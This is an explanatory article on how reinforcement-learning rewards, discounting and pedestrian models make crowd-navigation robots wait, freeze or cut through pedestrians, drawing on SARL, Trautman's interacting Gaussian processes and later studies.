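# Assertive and deferential behaviour in crowd-navigation robots trained by reinforcement learning

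## What it means for a robot in a crowd to be assertive or deferential

Crowd-navigation robots drive themselves, usually on wheels, through places where people walk, such as hospital corridors, shopping malls and pavements. Some deliver post, food or medicines, and others guide visitors. Engineers used to write the rules these robots follow to avoid people. Since about 2016, many research groups have instead used reinforcement learning, in which the robot learns the rules by trial and error in a simulated crowd. The resulting robots differ a good deal in how they share space. Some keep to their path and leave people to step aside, while others wait, detour or stop.

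A robot might be driving down a corridor at 1 metre per second when a woman walks out of a side passage at the same speed. Each is 3 metres from the point where their paths cross, so they will collide in three seconds unless one of them changes speed or direction. Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues (2023), in *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms*, call such an encounter a conflict. The woman may slow down or bend her path so that the robot passes in front of her, or the robot may slow down or swing behind her so that she passes first. Both may also stop, and then perhaps both start again.

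A robot is assertive when its path conflicts with a pedestrian's and it keeps its course or speed, so that the pedestrian has to adjust. It is deferential, or yielding, when it slows, stops or turns so that the pedestrian can keep her course. Many encounters fall in between, with each giving way a little. A robot that speeds up and clears the crossing before the pedestrian has to adjust is neither assertive nor deferential, but if she has to slow down for it, the robot is being assertive.

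"Assertive" and "deferential" are narrower terms than "aggressive" as researchers use it. *Crowd-Robot Interaction* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2018) compares several learned robots in the same simulated crowd. CADRL passed the people in the middle "aggressively", while LSTM-RL slowed down sharply between the fourth and eighth seconds and arrived late. But the researchers had set the simulated people in that test to ignore the robot, so nobody could have made way for it. "Aggressive" there describes how the robot's path looked on the plot, not how a real pedestrian would have responded.

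Deference also differs from caution. A cautious robot keeps the risk of collision low by driving slowly, leaving wide margins and stopping when in doubt. This often lets people through as well. But if the robot stops in a doorway because someone is approaching, it avoids a collision, yet everyone who wants to use the door has to wait or squeeze past, much as if the robot had pushed ahead. At the extreme, the robot freezes, stopping or making needless evasive moves because it judges every way forward unsafe.

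### What researchers expect of a robot among people

Francis and colleagues define a socially navigating robot as one that reaches its own goals while adjusting its behaviour so that its presence leaves the people around it no worse off, and perhaps better off. They divide this into eight principles: safety, comfort, legibility (people can tell where the robot is heading), politeness, compliance with social norms, understanding of other agents, proactivity, and fitness to the context. The robot should optimise the first seven as well as reach its goal, and the context determines how much weight each one gets. For example, a robot rushing an emergency drug to a doctor may put speed above politeness, but a robot carrying post through the same hospital has less reason to do so.

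Politeness tends towards deference, since it includes not cutting people off. Proactivity can be either assertive or deferential. The group gives the example of a four-way road junction where every driver is careful, so nobody moves until somebody either goes first or waves the others through. Two pedestrians who dodge to the same side or reach a doorway together can get stuck in the same way, and a robot that only ever waits would prolong the standoff. But a robot can take the initiative and still be deferential. In another of the group's examples, it ends the hesitation by proposing that a person enter the lift first.

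The ideal outcomes that they list for common situations also have the robot yield in some places and go ahead in others. A robot should let the person inside a room come out before it enters, and should go first when it is the one leaving. For a plain crossing like the one in the corridor, they ask only that both get past without a collision, and leave the order open unless the person gestures to the robot to wait. This account grew out of a 2022 symposium of researchers and records what specialists think desirable, which may not match what pedestrians want.

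### How a robot learns a way of moving

In reinforcement learning, a robot learns what to do by trying actions and shifting towards those that score well. At each time step it receives a description of the situation, called the state. In SARL, a 2018 system by Chen and colleagues, the state includes the position, velocity and size of the robot and of every person, along with the robot's own goal and preferred speed, but not the people's goals. The robot then picks one of 80 velocities (five speeds in each of sixteen directions) as its action. The simulator moves everyone forward one step and returns a reward, which is positive for reaching the goal and negative for hitting someone or coming uncomfortably close. The policy is the learned rule that turns states into actions, and training looks for the policy with the highest total reward over a whole run.

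That total counts later rewards for less. SARL uses the formula

$$V = \sum_{t} \gamma^{\,t \cdot v}\, R_t$$

where *R* is the reward at time *t*, *v* is the robot's preferred speed, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, as in SARL, and a preferred speed of 1 metre per second, a reward of 1 for arriving is worth 0.35 after ten seconds and 0.28 after twelve. Two seconds spent letting someone pass therefore cost the robot about a fifth of what it stood to gain. No line of the reward mentions who should go first. The discount alone already puts a price on waiting.

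Most simulated pedestrians follow one of two models. Under optimal reciprocal collision avoidance (ORCA), a walker rules out every velocity that would lead to a collision and takes the remaining one closest to its preferred velocity. Each walker in an encounter does half of the avoiding, so they need not communicate. In the social force model, goals attract walkers, other walkers and obstacles repel them, and the sum of these forces sets their motion. Both models can also steer a robot, and researchers often use them as baselines for learned robots. Kabir and Mysorewala (2025), in *Socially aware navigation for mobile robots*, object that such fixed models often cannot adapt to the way people change their behaviour. ORCA's even split matters most for the question of who yields, because a robot that trains among walkers who always do their half can come to rely on this.

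SARL's neural network, which estimates how much reward a given state will lead to, first learned by imitation from 3,000 runs steered by ORCA. It then learned by trial and error over 10,000 more runs. In these, the robot chose its actions at random half of the time at the start and a tenth of the time later on, so that it would discover manoeuvres that ORCA never makes. Training took about ten hours on a desktop processor. The main reasons for using simulation are that it needs so little time and computing power and that simulated collisions hurt nobody.

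A policy trained in simulation also has to work on a real robot, which is harder. In a doctoral thesis at the University of Illinois, *Learning Structured Interaction Models for Robot Navigation in Human Environments*, Liu (2024) tested such a policy on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled research robot, in a room 5 metres square with one to four people. The robot succeeded in 15 of 18 trials (83%). In the failures it turned too widely and hit a wall, which is unsurprising because the policy had been trained on an open plane. Liu also reports that the robot's sensors located people imprecisely, which made it behave differently than in simulation. Eighteen trials in one room are enough to show that the transfer can work, but hardly enough to say how often the robot would yield in a busy building.

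### Measuring who gave way

Researchers mostly compare policies over several hundred simulated runs; SARL's tests and Liu's each used 500. The usual measures are better at showing whether the robot arrived than who made room for it.

| Measure | Definition | What it reveals about who gave way |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | Share of runs in which the robot reaches its goal | Nothing on its own: people may have cleared the path, or the robot may have gone round them |
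| Collision rate | Share of runs with a collision, or collisions per run | A collision means that neither side gave way enough; a clean run may be to the credit of either |
| Timeout rate | Share of runs in which time runs out before the robot arrives | A high rate suggests a robot that waits too long or freezes |
| Navigation time | Seconds from start to goal, often over successful runs only | A short time fits an assertive robot, but also a skilful one |
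| Minimum distance | Closest approach to any person during a run | The same figure results whichever party swerved |
| Intrusion time ratio | Share of time steps in which the robot occupies space that a person is about to walk through | The most direct sign that the robot cut in, as long as the person did not react |

Collision counts can mislead even in real buildings, because they partly depend on how people behave around the robot. Francis and colleagues relay reports of robots that had a good record around their developers but then ran into visitors, probably because the developers had unconsciously learned to keep their distance.

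In tests where the simulated walkers reacted to the robot, a robot steered by SARL crossed the crowd in 10.58 seconds on average, compared with 12.29 for ORCA. SARL was within 20 centimetres of someone for 2% of that time, compared with 10% for CADRL, so it does not seem to have gained its speed by passing close to people. However, Chen and colleagues report the robot's travel time but not the walkers', and the robot could in principle have saved time by slowing them down.

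The intrusion time ratio comes closest to measuring how assertive or deferential a robot is. Liu computes it as the fraction of time steps in a run in which the robot overlaps with a position that some person will actually occupy within the next five steps. The thesis pairs it with a social distance, the average gap between the robot and the nearest person during these intrusions. In Liu's simulations the walkers ignore the robot, so their future positions are where they would have gone without it. Real people, however, step aside. If the robot in the corridor pushes across early enough for the woman to swerve, her actual path goes around it, and the ratio may be zero even though the robot was plainly assertive. The ratio is therefore a good measure of deference when simulated walkers ignore the robot, but it is doubtful in other settings.

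Ideally, one would measure a pedestrian's delay or detour against a comparable walk without a robot. Francis and colleagues recommend a similar measure, aggregated time, which is how long a chosen group of cooperating agents takes to reach its goals. They consider well-run surveys of the people involved more meaningful than any computed figure, but also expensive and hard to reproduce. Kabir and Mysorewala still count the lack of standard social measures among the field's main problems.

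### A short history

The first robots to move among the public with some social awareness were the museum guides RHINO, in Germany, and MINERVA, in the United States, in the late 1990s, but they did not learn to navigate by reinforcement. That approach starts with CADRL, from MIT. In *Decentralized Non-communicating Multiagent Collision Avoidance with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2016) trained two simulated agents with the same policy to get around each other, and report paths more than 26% better than ORCA's in time to the goal. In a crowd, CADRL considered only the person who posed the worst problem. In *Socially Aware Motion Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Everett and colleagues (2017) added norms such as passing on the right, reasoning that it is easier to specify what a robot must not do than how people walk, and drove a real vehicle at walking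 speed among many pedestrians. SARL, from EPFL in Lausanne, then considered the whole crowd, giving each person a weight, called attention, for how much they matter to the robot's next move. In one published example, the heaviest weight went to someone about to come close rather than to the nearest person. *Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments* (Shen, Ou and colleagues, 2026) traces the subsequent development through richer networks for modelling who influences whom, and through hybrids of learned policies with classical planners. Liu's work belongs to a later step, in which the robot also forecasts where people are going and loses reward for entering those places. With forecast and penalty together, the intrusion time ratio in a dense simulated crowd fell from 16% to 4%, and the success rate rose from 67% to 89%. Constrained training instead leaves intrusion out of the reward and sets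 a cost limit, the amount of intrusion the robot is allowed per run.

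## Why cautious robots freeze in dense crowds

Robots froze in crowds well before anyone trained them by reinforcement learning. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) traced the problem to the way robots predicted people's movements. A typical planner (the software that chooses the robot's path) forecast where each person would go, then looked for a path that avoided all the predicted ones. In a dense enough crowd there is no such path, so the robot freezes. The paper's remedy was a robot that predicts people will make room for it, which also makes it more assertive.

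### How separate predictions block the way

A robot can freeze when its planner predicts each person's movement separately, for example by assuming that they will keep their current speed and direction. People don't walk that regularly, so the planner surrounds each forecast with a region where the person is likely to be. The region grows the further ahead the planner looks, because it has no later observations to correct the forecast. The robot must avoid all of these regions, and in a crowd they soon merge.

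Suppose three people are walking abreast towards a robot in a corridor 3 metres wide. Each is 50 centimetres across, with gaps of 60 centimetres between them and 15 centimetres at either wall. The robot is 40 centimetres wide, so it fits through either of the middle gaps, and it will meet the group in three seconds. If the planner widens each person's region by 10 centimetres on both sides for every second ahead, each middle gap shrinks by 20 centimetres a second. One second ahead, the gap is 40 centimetres, exactly the width of the robot. Three seconds ahead, when the robot would be passing through, the regions cover the whole corridor, so the robot stops even though it had room to pass.

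Robots replan several times a second, and their forecasts of people's movements become more precise as people come closer, but this helps less than one might expect. If the robot had kept going, its forecast one second before it met the people would still have left a gap no wider than the robot.

### Why better prediction does not cure it

One response is to predict people's movements more accurately. Some groups built more detailed models of how individuals walk. Others held the uncertainty at the level of the sensors' measurement error because they expected the robot to replan soon anyway. This works in the corridor: if the uncertainty regions do not grow, the gaps stay at 60 centimetres and the robot drives through.

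With a fourth person, only 1 of the 3 metres is left free. If the four people spread out evenly from wall to wall, the three gaps between them are 33 centimetres each, and the robot cannot pass even if it knows exactly where they will walk.

Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, his doctoral thesis at Caltech, makes the point in general form. The planner looks for the robot path with the lowest expected cost:

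$$J(f_R \mid z) = \int c(f_R, f_1, \dots, f_n)\; p(f_1, \dots, f_n \mid z)\; df$$

Here *f*<sub>R</sub> is the robot's path, *f*<sub>1</sub> to *f*<sub>n</sub> are the paths of the *n* people, and *z* is everything the robot has observed so far. The cost *c* is the length of the robot's path plus penalties for collisions, and *p* is the probability of each set of human paths. If the planner knew those paths perfectly, all the probability would be on one set, and the expected cost would be the cost of steering around them. Each extra person takes up more of a fixed floor area, so even the lowest-cost path gets longer or runs into somebody. Uncertainty can only make this worse, because it spreads people's likely positions over more of the floor, so a crowd that freezes a planner with perfect knowledge will also freeze one that has to predict people's paths.

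Trautman concludes that the lowest cost rises without limit as the crowd grows. The proof does not establish the density at which a given robot will freeze, which depends on the robot's width and how people are arranged. A sparse crowd can be enough. In one of the thesis's examples, a few people walking shoulder to shoulder force the robot to go all the way around them, though they would have let it through.

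In this argument, "perfect" prediction means that the planner has the exact paths people will take, assuming those paths do not depend on the robot. But real pedestrians react to the robot. In the corridor, if the two people in the middle each move just 10 centimetres aside, the gap between them widens from 33 to 53 centimetres. Trautman shows recorded tracks of people walking abreast who move apart as another pedestrian approaches from the front. A planner that treats people's paths as fixed cannot find such a gap, because the gap does not exist until the robot heads for it.

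### Predicting the robot and the crowd together

Trautman proposes joint prediction, in which the planner treats the robot as one more walker and predicts everyone's paths together, with each walker making some room for the others. He rejects planners that assume people will give way to whatever path the robot picks, because the robot would then move as if it controlled the crowd, making it obnoxious and possibly dangerous.

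The method is called interacting Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over curves, in this case over the smooth paths that a walker might take given their track so far. The planner begins with a separate distribution for each person and one for the robot, and multiplies them by an interaction term ψ:

$$p(f_R, f_1, \dots, f_n \mid z) = \frac{1}{Z}\;\psi(f_R, f_1, \dots, f_n)\; p(f_R \mid z_R)\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(f_i \mid z_i)$$

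*Z* only rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to one. The interaction term is a product over every pair of walkers and every time step, and each factor is

$$1 - \alpha\, e^{-d^2/2h^2}$$

where *d* is the distance between the two walkers at that moment, *h* sets the safety margin and α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the margin counts. With α at 0.99 and *h* at half a metre, for instance, a moment at which two walkers are 20 centimetres apart multiplies the probability of the whole combination by 0.09. At a distance of 1 metre the factor is 0.87. Combinations of paths with near-collisions therefore become very improbable.

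The planner draws many such combinations at random, picks the most probable one and moves the robot one step along its path in that combination. Then it observes everyone again and repeats. With four people in the corridor, a combination in which the middle two drift apart and the robot passes between them can be fairly probable, because people often drift by 10 centimetres. Joint prediction therefore allows the robot to head for a gap that people have yet to open, but it doesn't commit the robot to being assertive, because the same calculation can also bend or slow the robot's own path.

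### The Caltech cafeteria experiment

*Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (Trautman, Ma and colleagues, 2013) reported a test of the idea among real people. A small wheeled robot had to travel 6 metres through a Caltech cafeteria at lunchtime, across a 20-square-metre area between the buffet, the pizza counter and the soda fountain. Between five and thirty people were there at a time, following no script, though signs at the doors warned them of a robot and of filming. At first hardly anyone noticed the robot in the denser crowds, so the team gave it a roughly human torso, a tablet for a face and a sun hat. Three overhead stereo cameras tracked people, but the planner received only the five tracks most likely to lead to a collision, about what sensors on the robot could have supplied. The team attempted around 800 runs over about three months and collected 488.

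The experiment compared two cooperative planners with a non-cooperative one, which predicted each person's movement separately, and with human drivers steering by remote control. One cooperative planner assumed a single destination for each person. The other allowed for several, learned from records of where people lingered. A run counted as unsafe if the operator stopped the robot. The operator had to stop it when it came within a metre of someone and neither the robot nor the person was making progress towards avoiding a collision.

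| Who steered | Runs | Unsafe runs | Share unsafe | Share unsafe, adjusted for density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-cooperative planner | 126 | 80 | 63% | 63% |
| Cooperative planner, one destination per person | 89 | 25 | 28% | 42% |
| Cooperative planner, several destinations | 108 | 21 | 19% | 32% |
| Human driver | 85 | 0, by design | – | – |

With crowd density accounted for, the non-cooperative planner was unsafe about twice as often as the better cooperative one. Trautman and colleagues conclude that it was unsafe more than three times as often, but it also faced denser crowds. When they sorted the runs into bands by density, 46% of its runs fell into the four densest bands, compared with 19% of the better cooperative planner's. The last column of the table corrects for this by applying each planner's unsafe rate in each band to the non-cooperative planner's mix of crowds. The twofold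 difference is still large, although some bands contain only a handful of runs.

How the non-cooperative planner failed also fits the theory. It found no safe path through the middle of the crowd, so it crept along the walls, but the robot could not steer precisely enough to do that without trouble. A fourth, purely reactive planner drove straight towards the goal at up to 0.3 metres per second and slowed whenever a collision looked likely. It was always safe, but above 0.55 people per square metre it froze and waited for the crowd to thin out.

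Trautman and colleagues describe the better cooperative planner as comparable with human drivers in crowds of nearly 1 person per square metre, which they call shoulder to shoulder, but their results only partly support this. The planner was nearly as fast as the drivers at most densities, but all five of its runs in the two densest bands were unsafe, while the drivers' runs counted as safe by definition. The crowd was also not entirely natural, because an operator stayed within a few metres of the robot throughout, and the researchers accept that this probably influenced people.

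### When people do not make room

Joint prediction keeps the robot from freezing by assuming that people will cooperate. If they cooperate less than the planner predicts, the robot will move into space that nobody clears. A pedestrian may not make way because they are looking at a phone, carrying a tray or unwilling to move for a machine.

Trautman answers that observations override the assumption. As the robot approaches somebody who is not moving aside, the evidence against cooperation builds up until it outweighs the initial expectation, and the robot goes around. He reports seeing this in the cafeteria. His answer is persuasive for a robot as slow as his, which could stop from full speed in half a second. A faster or heavier robot has less time to correct a wrong assumption, and by then the pedestrian may have jumped aside in alarm, which the robot would record as cooperation.

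Deciding how much cooperation to expect is harder. *Modeling Cooperative Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (2017) argues that hand-written functions of distance, such as the interaction term above, capture simple encounters but don't generalise to complex crowds. It proposes learning the joint distribution of paths instead. The cafeteria team similarly criticised reciprocal velocity obstacles, a forerunner of ORCA. This method assumes that everyone picks velocities by the same fixed rule. With noisy tracking data, it failed to respond even to a single person walking straight at the robot.

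In *Real Time Crowd Navigation from First Principles of Probability Theory*, Trautman and Patel (2020) partly agree with the critics. They call a person's willingness to depart from their intended path "flexibility", and they prove that an interaction term with freely chosen settings, like *h* and α, imposes an assumption about flexibility that the data do not support. Their new version has no such settings and derives the interaction entirely from the predicted paths and their spread, so a person whose path is harder to predict counts as more flexible. In the slides for the paper, they state that misjudging flexibility makes a robot either overaggressive or so cautious that it freezes. They also concede that their measure is crude. For example, it treats passing on the left and on the right as equally acceptable, while most people prefer one side. Uncertainty is also a questionable stand-in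 for willingness to yield, since a child running about is unpredictable but may not be watching for the robot.

### Freezing in learned policies

A policy trained by reinforcement learning need not forecast anyone's path explicitly, so the argument about merging regions does not apply to it directly. It can still learn to treat doing nothing as the safest action in a crowd. Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026), in *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, point out that large collision penalties encourage this, and designers often counter it with penalties for each time step or for running out of time. A frozen policy may stand still, swing back and forth between two directions, or take a long detour, so that the run ends in a timeout or a needlessly long path.

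Trautman and Patel tested older planners and learned policies on recordings of real pedestrians. They removed one person from the recording, gave the robot that person's start and destination, and compared the robot's path with the one the person had walked. The dynamic window approach, a widely used non-learning planner, took long detours. Its paths averaged 12.1 metres, compared with 8.7 for the humans, and the longest was about four times the length of the human one. Among the learned policies, CADRL froze. SARL, which had had no collisions in its own simulator, kept moving and took slightly shorter paths than the humans, but in 17% of runs it came within 21 centimetres of somebody, closer than any two people in the recording had passed each other.

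Trautman and Patel attribute SARL's aggressive behaviour to training with simulated people who made way for the robot too readily. The recorded pedestrians in the test have the opposite flaw, since they cannot step aside for the robot at all. The test therefore probably makes an assertive policy look more dangerous than it would be among people who can move out of its way. A crowd that never reacts also makes CADRL's freezing easier to understand.

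Two earlier systems set out to prevent freezing. In *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2018) used a learned policy for local steering, on the grounds that it takes coordination between robot and people into account. Their system also helps a robot that gets lost because the crowd hides the walls and corners it uses to work out its position. When its position estimate becomes unreliable, the robot heads for one of several recovery points, which are places on the map with many recognisable corners. It chooses a point partly by how easy it is to reach through the crowd, which it estimates using the value function (a prediction of future reward) learned during training.

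Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues (2020) took a more deferential approach in *Frozone*. Their system predicts pedestrians' paths and marks out a potential freezing zone, where the robot is liable to get stuck, so that the robot can avoid it early. This works only while there is free space elsewhere. According to Zhang and colleagues, the highest density in Frozone's controlled tests was 0.10 people per square metre, well below the density during the cafeteria's busier periods.

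Zhang and colleagues trained policies in far denser crowds, with 11 to 16 simulated pedestrians in a square 3 metres on a side. They then tested with up to 21 pedestrians, or 2.33 per square metre, to see how the policies perform in crowds denser than any in training. Their main measure is safe success, the share of runs in which the robot reaches its goal without touching anyone. Each figure below comes from 500 runs.

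| Method | 11 people | 15 people | 17 people | 21 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues' full system | 96.2% | 94.8% | 94.0% | 86.4% |
| Same system without the closeness reward | 95.8% | 95.6% | 92.6% | 79.6% |
| LSTM-RL, given the same description of the crowd | 91.2% | 85.8% | 83.6% | 74.8% |
| ORCA, given everyone's exact position and velocity | 95.2% | 92.8% | 87.8% | 74.8% |
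| DS-RNN, an earlier learned policy | 43.6% | 36.2% | 28.2% | 12.0% |
| SARL | 47.0% | 34.0% | 28.0% | 9.8% |

The full system stood still less than 1% of the time and reached its goal in more than 98% of runs, counting those with collisions. Its lead exceeded 60 percentage points only over SARL and DS-RNN, and was less than 12 points over ORCA and LSTM-RL even in the densest crowd.

Most of the improvement comes from how the robot encodes the crowd for its network. The network has a fixed number of input slots for pedestrians, and the system fills only some of them, with the nearest people in order of distance. The rest always hold the same placeholder value. Removing this cap changed nothing at 15 people. At 17, slots that had been empty throughout training were filled, and safe success dropped to 25%. At 21, it was 2%. Many of the failures in unfamiliar crowds were therefore caused by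 inputs that were absent from training, not by caution or aggression.

The reward accounts for a smaller part, about 7 points at 21 people. It includes a penalty for being close to others, which the system scales down as more people gather nearby, so the robot has less reason to hold back for any one person in a denser crowd. Without the scaling, the penalty would grow with each additional neighbour and could outweigh the reward for reaching the goal. With the unscaled penalty, safe success at 21 people was 80.4%, hardly better than with no penalty.

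ORCA's results complicate Trautman and Krause's diagnosis. ORCA assumes that people cooperate by doing half of the avoiding, and in this test it had everyone's exact position, yet it froze more often as the crowd grew denser. With enough neighbours, no velocity avoids them all. A robot in a dense crowd may need to assume that people will make room, but assuming a fixed half share is evidently not always enough.

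The study measures collisions and time spent standing still, but not how far pedestrians moved to make way for the robot. At 2.33 people per square metre, each person has 0.43 square metres of floor. A robot can hardly keep moving through such a crowd unless people step aside, so its success probably depends a good deal on the rules that control the simulated pedestrians.

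## How rewards for progress, collisions and comfort decide between waiting and cutting through

Most rewards for crowd navigation, like SARL's, have no term for who should go first. The robot gets less reward for arriving late, colliding or passing close to people, so a well-trained robot waits for a pedestrian when waiting loses it less reward than going ahead. Kabir and Mysorewala found that every system they surveyed rewards reaching the goal and penalizes collisions and uncomfortable closeness. Many designers add a reward for progress, or penalties for elapsed time, running out of time or jerky movement. Some also reward yielding directly, or limit the robot's intrusions into people's space with a constraint separate from the reward.

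### The price of a one-second wait

SARL's reward has only the three basic terms, which makes its trade-offs easy to calculate. Its form goes back to CADRL, and *A New Trajectory-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Comprehensive Crowd Navigation Performance* (2025) still uses the same values. At each time step the robot receives

$$R = \begin{cases} -0.25 & \text{if } d < 0 \text{ (a collision)} \\ -0.1 + d/2 & \text{if } 0 \le d < 0.2 \\ 1 & \text{on reaching the goal} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

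where *d* is the gap in metres between the robot and the nearest person, at its smallest during the step. The second line is the discomfort penalty. It starts from zero at a gap of 20 centimetres and grows to 0.1 as the gap closes.

Only the discount gives the robot a reason to hurry, because the goal bonus is 1 whenever it arrives. At a preferred speed of 1 metre per second, a goal *T* seconds away is worth 0.9<sup>*T*</sup>, and waiting for *w* seconds costs

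$$0.9^{T} - 0.9^{T+w} = 0.9^{T}\,(1 - 0.9^{w})$$

A one-second wait costs a tenth of whatever the goal is worth at that moment.

Suppose the robot in the corridor is five seconds from its goal when the woman walks out. If it drives on, it will be 10 centimetres from her for two time steps, at a penalty of 0.05 each, or about 0.10 in total. If it waits one second for her to pass, the value of the goal drops from 0.590 to 0.531. This loss of 0.059 is smaller than the penalty, so the robot waits. But if she needs two seconds to get past, the value drops to 0.478, a loss of 0.112, and the robot cuts through. The loss equals the penalty at a wait of about 1.8 seconds.

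The same method shows how much collision risk a second is worth. Suppose now that driving on would normally leave plenty of room, but there is a probability *p* that the woman changes direction and they collide. In SARL's simulator a collision ends the run, so the robot loses 0.25 and the goal as well. Driving on beats waiting for one second if

$$(1-p) \times 0.590 - p \times 0.25 > 0.531$$

which holds as long as *p* is below 0.059/0.840, or 7%. That is about one collision in fourteen such encounters, to save one second each time.

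Raising the collision penalty makes the robot more careful, but less so than one might expect. Quadrupling the penalty to 1 lowers the acceptable risk only to 3.7%, because most of the loss from a collision already came from not reaching the goal. Changing the discount from 0.9 to 0.95 per second lowers the acceptable risk almost as much, to 3.8%, because waiting a second then reduces the goal's value by 5% instead of 10%.

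| Time from the goal | Value of the goal | Cost of a one-second wait | Longest wait worth making to avoid two steps at 10 cm | Collision risk worth taking to save one second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.349 | 0.035 | 3.2 seconds | 5.8% |
| 5 seconds | 0.590 | 0.059 | 1.8 seconds | 7.0% |
| 1 second | 0.900 | 0.090 | 1.1 seconds | 7.8% |

The robot waits less as it gets closer to its goal, because each second of waiting reduces the discounted value of reaching the goal by a tenth, and that value is larger when the goal is near. From ten seconds away it would wait up to three seconds to avoid passing the woman closely, but from one second away it would wait hardly more than one. If its goal is a lift or a service counter, it therefore waits least where people are likely to be standing.

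Faster robots are also less inclined to wait, because the discount increases with preferred speed. A one-second wait reduces the goal's value by 19% at a preferred speed of 2 metres per second, and by 5% at half a metre per second.

These figures assume exact values for each situation, but SARL's network estimates them. At every step, the robot adds the immediate reward for each available velocity to the discounted estimated value of the situation that would follow, then picks the velocity with the highest total. Errors in the estimates can make the robot wait too long or not long enough.

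Chen and colleagues compared policies trained with the same reward at a moment when two people were about to cross the robot's direct path. CADRL and LSTM-RL gave high values to driving fast towards the goal, which was dangerous. SARL gave low values to full speed in all the dangerous directions, so it slowed down and waited. A version of SARL that also took account of how the people affected one another turned to pass behind them. The same reward thus led to different behaviour, depending on how well each network predicted what would happen next.

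The test results also show how the reward weighs speed against safety. When simulated walkers reacted to the robot, ORCA never collided and never came within 20 centimetres of anyone, as its design ensures. CADRL collided in 3% of runs and reached the goal in only 94%, but its successful runs were about a second and a half shorter. Its average reward was 0.291, compared with 0.284 for ORCA. Chen and colleagues attribute ORCA's low reward to short-sighted and conservative behaviour. But the measure ranks a robot that collided in 3% of runs above one that never collided, so it gives a lot of weight to saving a second and a half.

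### Close passing costs less in the released code

In Chen and colleagues' published formula, the discomfort penalty applies in full at every time step. *RelationalGraphLearning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2020), the code released for a later system by SARL's first author, also includes SARL, but it multiplies the penalty by the length of the time step, 0.25 seconds. A comment in the code describes this as an adjustment for the frame rate.

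The penalty for a gap of 10 centimetres is then 0.0125 per step, so the robot loses 0.025 over the two steps beside the woman instead of 0.10. It still loses 0.059 by waiting one second. Cutting through now loses less than half as much reward as waiting, so the robot drives on. The longest worthwhile wait falls from 1.1 seconds to 0.3 when the robot is one second from its goal, from 1.8 to 0.4 at five seconds, and from 3.2 to 0.7 at ten seconds. Waiting a whole second is worthwhile only when the robot is more than 13 seconds from its goal, and SARL's average run in the tests was shorter than that.

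The adjustment is reasonable because without it, halving the time step would double the penalty for the same pass. But it makes the discomfort penalty four times weaker than in the printed formula. If the 2018 experiments used the same line of code, SARL was trained with this weaker penalty. Someone who rebuilds the reward from the paper will therefore train a more deferential robot than someone who downloads the code, even though both could say they used SARL's reward.

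In one set of experiments, Chen and colleagues made the simulated people ignore the robot and removed the discomfort penalty to test only collision avoidance. The path on which CADRL passed people "aggressively" comes from that set, so nothing in its reward discouraged it from passing within a centimetre of somebody.

### Paying for progress and charging for time

A robot that starts training at random may seldom reach its goal, so a bonus for arriving gives it little to learn from. Many designers therefore add a progress reward, which pays the robot for each metre by which it gets closer:

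$$r_{\text{progress}} = k\,(D_{t-1} - D_t)$$

Here *D* is the distance to the goal and *k* is the reward per metre of progress. *DenseCAvoid* (2020), a system for navigating dense crowds, gives the robot 2.5 per metre, 20 for reaching the goal and 10 for each intermediate waypoint. The waypoints lead the robot around obstacles and speed up training.

Over a whole run, the progress reward adds up to *k* times the distance covered towards the goal, regardless of the route or the time taken. Without a discount, a robot that waits ten seconds for a family to pass therefore collects exactly as much progress reward as one that cuts through them. With a discount, waiting delays all the remaining rewards, and under SARL's discount each second of delay reduces their value by a tenth. A robot that backs up to let someone out of a doorway loses some reward immediately but regains most of it when it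 moves forward again. Early in training, before the robot can estimate later rewards well, the immediate loss may still discourage it from backing up.

A robot also earns the progress reward when it never reaches its goal. Under the weights in *DenseCAvoid*, a robot that starts 8 metres from its goal can earn 20 for progress and 20 for arriving, leaving aside the waypoints. If it drives 5 metres to the edge of a crowd and freezes there, it keeps 12.5, whereas under SARL's reward it would get nothing. *Reward Function Design for Crowd Simulation via Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a study of simulated crowds for video games, includes a penalty for not finishing in its measure of performance, so that an agent gains no advantage by stopping halfway.

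A step penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the robot's reward at every time step until it arrives. Waiting therefore reduces the total reward equally anywhere on the journey, whereas under a discount it reduces it more near the goal. With four steps per second, a penalty of 0.015 per step would take away 0.06 for a one-second wait, about the same as SARL's reward does when the robot is five seconds from the goal.

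Step penalties have a drawback when a collision ends the run, because the collision also stops the penalties. At 0.06 per second, a robot with no prospect of reaching its goal loses as much reward by waiting just over four seconds as it would from SARL's collision penalty of 0.25. A designer who penalises time therefore needs a much larger collision penalty, or the robot may learn to crash in order to end the run early.

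A timeout penalty targets freezing more directly, because it applies only if the robot fails to arrive within the time limit. *Learning Dynamic Weight Adjustment for Spatial-Temporal Trajectory Planning in Crowd Navigation* (2024) combines one with a step penalty and a collision penalty. The collision penalty is 150 at or above a set safe speed and 50 below it, so a robot that has to risk a collision does better to move slowly. The timeout penalty is 1,500, which equals the penalty for ten fast collisions or thirty slow ones if a collision does not also end the run.

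In this system, the learned policy only adjusts the weights of a conventional planner, which still searches for a safe path. If the policy chose the robot's velocities directly, this reward might well lead it to push through people. The penalty of 1,500 also applies when the planner repeatedly fails to find a safe path. This often happens because the policy has made the planner too aggressive or too conservative, so the reward discourages both extremes.

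SARL has no timeout penalty. The simulator stops a run after 30 seconds, and SARL's discount would reduce even a penalty of 1 at that point to only 0.04 at the start of the run. The code in *RelationalGraphLearning* also stores only runs that end at the goal or in a collision, so the network learns nothing from a run in which the robot freezes until time runs out. Leaving these runs out is odd, since *A New Trajectory-Oriented Approach* attributes most timeouts under the same 30-second limit to the freezing robot problem.

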